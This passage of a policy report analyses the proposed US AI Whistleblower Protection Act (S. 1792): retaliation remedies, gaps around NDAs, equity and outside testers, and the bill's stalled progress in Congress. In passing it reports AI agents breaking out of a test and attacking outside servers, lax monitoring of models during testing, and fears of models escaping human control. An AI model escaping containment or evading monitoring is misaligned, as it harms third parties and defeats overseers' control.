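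The House Democrats asked about particular cases, which Grassley had mostly not done in 2024. A full answer would show whether OpenAI had fired the three for talking to METR, leaking designs or something else. But the signatories were in the minority party, as Grassley was in 2024, and could not compel OpenAI to reply.

On 31 August, OpenAI answered Representative Casar's August letter about the Hugging Face breach, largely by referring him to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by outside researchers, according to a follow-up letter from his office. In October the Democrats complained that this answer had left out an important fact. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives had replied that testing had to move fast so that the models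 could ship on time.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the October letter by early December. Grassley, whose whistleblower bill was still pending in the Senate, does not appear to have commented publicly on the firings.

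## What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, cites his 2024 letter to Altman as background. The letter was about contracts, but the bill is mostly about firing and other punishment and deals with contracts only in its final paragraph.

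### Who could report what, and to whom

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would bar employers from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting, harassing or otherwise discriminating against people because they made a protected disclosure. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to any business that pays them for work, so a hospital that uses an AI system to read scans would have the same duties as OpenAI.

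One of the two kinds of problem people could report is an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The danger provision addresses the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity.

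The other is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain AI about as capable as the best available. Saunders described such a lapse at OpenAI in his Senate testimony.

The act would protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that what they are reporting is an AI violation or a security lapse, even if they turn out to be wrong. Courts applying similar laws usually ask whether the person sincerely held that belief and whether someone with the same training and information could have held it too.

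Whistleblowers could report to the attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could go to a supervisor or to anyone else they reasonably believe has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in a government investigation of what they reported.

### How a fired employee would use it

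A fired employee would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Labor Department had not reached a final decision after 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. Either side could ask for a jury.

The bill borrows its burden of proof from 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), part of a law that Congress passed in 2000 to protect airline workers. The employee has to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in her firing, though not necessarily the main reason. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

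This would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's 2026 firings. If an employee accused of mishandling information showed that a protected report had contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove convincingly that it would have fired her for the policy violation alone.

The bill appears to give employees plenty of time to sue. They have six years from the retaliation or three years from when they learned the important facts, but never more than ten years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, take the deadline to be the later of the first two dates. The bill does not specify the later date, but the ten-year limit would serve no purpose on any other reading.

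But an employee can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department. S. 1792 adopts the procedures of the airline law, which gives workers 90 days to complain, and doesn't set a different deadline. An employee who waited a year to complain would therefore probably lose her claim, whatever the time limit for lawsuits.

An employee who won would get her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She would not get a whistleblower award, because S. 1792 creates no penalties that the government could share with her.

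The final paragraph provides that no contract, company policy or condition of employment can waive these rights. It also stops companies from requiring whistleblowers to go through arbitration before they can seek relief. Arbitration usually keeps disputes out of public view.

That would deal with only some of the terms in Kohn's complaint. OpenAI could not defend a firing by citing a clause that required its consent to a report. But the paragraph protects only the rights created by the bill, so it would not restore an SEC award that an employee had signed away. The bill also does not require companies to rewrite their agreements or tell former staff that they are free to speak. It does not require them to show the agreements to anyone either, so Grassley would still have had to ask Altman for the contracts if the bill had been law in August 2024.

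### An engineer with an NDA

Suppose an engineer at a California AI company concludes that its AI agents could break out of a test and attack outside servers, much as OpenAI's did in July 2026. She warns her managers, who do nothing. No law requires them to act, and her NDA has no exception for reports to regulators. She tells the Federal Trade Commission, and the company fires her. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses a similar case to argue for the bill.

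Rule 21F-17 would not help her much, because she reported a safety problem to an agency the rule does not cover, and she could not sue under it. The SEC might fine the company because the NDA could also deter securities tips, but the fine would not get her job back.

California's SB 53 might protect her, depending on her job and on how bad she thought the attack could be. Its AI whistleblower provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes an engineer who builds ordinary product features. The danger must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that cost its victims $20 million would fall far short of that threshold.

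If she did meet both conditions, SB 53 would be better than Grassley's bill in one respect. It forbids developers from entering into contracts that prevent such a report, so the NDA itself could break the law before she said anything.

S. 1792 would protect a whistleblower whatever her job was, if she reasonably believed that the danger she reported was substantial and specific and that her managers had not responded appropriately. Their inaction after her warning would be good evidence that they had not.

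The bill might still not protect her if she gave the agency internal test files, because it covers only a "lawful act". The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity for disclosures made to report a suspected violation of law, but this example involves no violation, so the company could argue that handing over the files was unlawful. A court might well reject that argument, but she would have to risk losing.

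If she sent the same warning to METR instead of the government, none of the three laws would protect it. Rule 21F-17 would not apply because METR is not the SEC, and neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 includes outside safety groups among the permitted recipients. The bill would therefore not have protected the contacts alleged in the 2026 firings. A lawyer could argue that an evaluator invited in by the company was "working for the employer" and had authority to investigate, but that argument seems weak for an independent nonprofit.

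She would have a better case if she could show that her earlier warning to her managers contributed to the firing, because the bill protects that warning even if it does not protect the message to METR.

### The case for the bill and the objections to it

Supporters of the bill mainly argue that the government depends on insiders to learn about AI risks. Coons, its lead Democratic sponsor, said that technology companies know much more about the harms of their products than regulators or independent researchers do. Obernolte, who sponsored the House version, emphasized national security. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a group of organizations urged Senate leaders on 10 June 2025 to pass the bill, arguing that whistleblowers are often the first to flag dangerous conduct that is not yet illegal. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from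 Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 signatories, including the National Whistleblower Center, which Kohn chairs.

The most detailed criticism comes from people who want the bill to pass. Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in it. The same three people also helped write the longer analysis by Gitau and colleagues, so the two pieces are not independent assessments.

Gitau and colleagues first object that the bill helps only after someone has spoken. An employee scared into silence by an NDA never makes a protected disclosure, so she never has a claim. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in March 2026 that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban, modeled on Rule 21F-17, on imposing or maintaining such agreements.

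S. 1792 contains no fines, which is probably its biggest weakness as a response to the problem Grassley raised in 2024. Companies have kept writing restrictive agreements even though the SEC can fine them for it. They might still remove these restrictions if the bill passes. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, has told them that their NDA templates may need updating if it does.

The second gap is that the bill covers only people the company pays, which leaves out unpaid outside testers. AI companies rely on academics and independent organizations to look for dangers in their models, and can cut off their access. Sayidali and colleagues concede that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to lose access, which may be why broad protection would be hard to write. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting only testers who have access under a written agreement, so companies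 could still shut out strangers who probe their systems without permission.

The third is equity. The bill provides double "back pay" without defining the term, and courts disagree about whether unvested shares count. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median engineer pay at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court excludes it, double back pay only equals what she would have earned.

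The bill is stronger on vested equity, which Kokotajlo risked losing. It forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" and allows "any other appropriate remedy", and Gitau and colleagues think an employee could likely recover vested shares under it. They still want Congress to write equity into the text, since few people will risk millions of dollars if recovery is only likely.

Gitau and colleagues also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that her employer could cite any cosmetic step as a response. They overstate the burden somewhat, because the reasonable-belief test applies to the response as well as to the danger. But the test does not solve a worse problem with the wording. An engineer who discovers a danger in the morning and tells her boss that afternoon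 cannot reasonably believe that the company has failed to respond, because it has not had the chance. Read literally, the bill might protect only her second warning.

Companies could fairly object that "substantial and specific danger" is vague. Sayidali and colleagues reply that the phrase comes from the law protecting federal employees and that courts have interpreted it for decades. In one of those cases, Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that staff shortages were endangering the public. A federal appeals court said in 2010 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how serious it would be.

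That gives employers some guidance, but it could disappoint the bill's supporters. A flaw that would let agents attack servers next month fits the test fairly well. A researcher's fear that the next generation of models may escape human control is much harder to fit, because the harm, however serious, is uncertain and may be years away.

Chambers's case also bears on whether the bill should protect people who go public. The "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for this as a last resort, but the bill does not list the press among the permitted recipients of disclosures. Gitau and colleagues would add such protection where other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Federal employees can already make many disclosures to reporters, so Gitau and colleagues overstate when they call this protection unprecedented in the United States. Extending the same right to employees of private companies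 would still be a large step, because a leak to the press can reveal trade secrets to competitors as well as warn the public.

### The bill's progress in Congress

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in the Senate. One of them was Schatz, who had led the five senators' letter to Altman in 2024. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, sponsored the House companion, H.R. 3460.

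The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *S. 1792*, 2025). Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on it himself. More than a year later the bill was still in committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no hearings or other activity.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried another route, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill that nearly always passes. It was a sensible choice because most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had happened through the NDAA, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

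Their amendment is almost certainly SA 6115, which the Congressional Record (2026) lists under their two names on 24 June. Senators submitted more than 500 amendments to the defense bill that day. The Senate ordered SA 6115 "to lie on the table", which means only that it was available for a later vote, and most amendments submitted this way never get one.

Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792, but stronger because it protects contractors as well as employees. S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so that cannot be the difference. The amendment may cover people employed by a contracting firm, whom the bill arguably does not cover, or the article may be mistaken.

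A House subcommittee proposed a system for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department that would include protected disclosures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a client alert from Wiley. This proposal is much narrower than the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and it would not obviously help an OpenAI engineer whose concern had nothing to do with defense.

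On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, who had co-signed Warren's 2024 letter to OpenAI, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, as ML Strategies reported. The draft has its own AI whistleblower section, which makes it a rival to Obernolte's own bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill stronger than the draft but find the same three gaps in both.

The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years, including California's, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If the override covered SB 53's whistleblower provisions, employees could gain a federal right to sue but lose California's ban on contracts that silence them.

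By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December there was no sign that the Senate had voted on SA 6115 or that S. 1792 had left its committee. It was unclear whether the final defense bill would include any of Grassley's protections.

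S. 1792 expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Grassley's term runs until January 2029, so he could reintroduce the bill, but it would get a new number and start over in committee.
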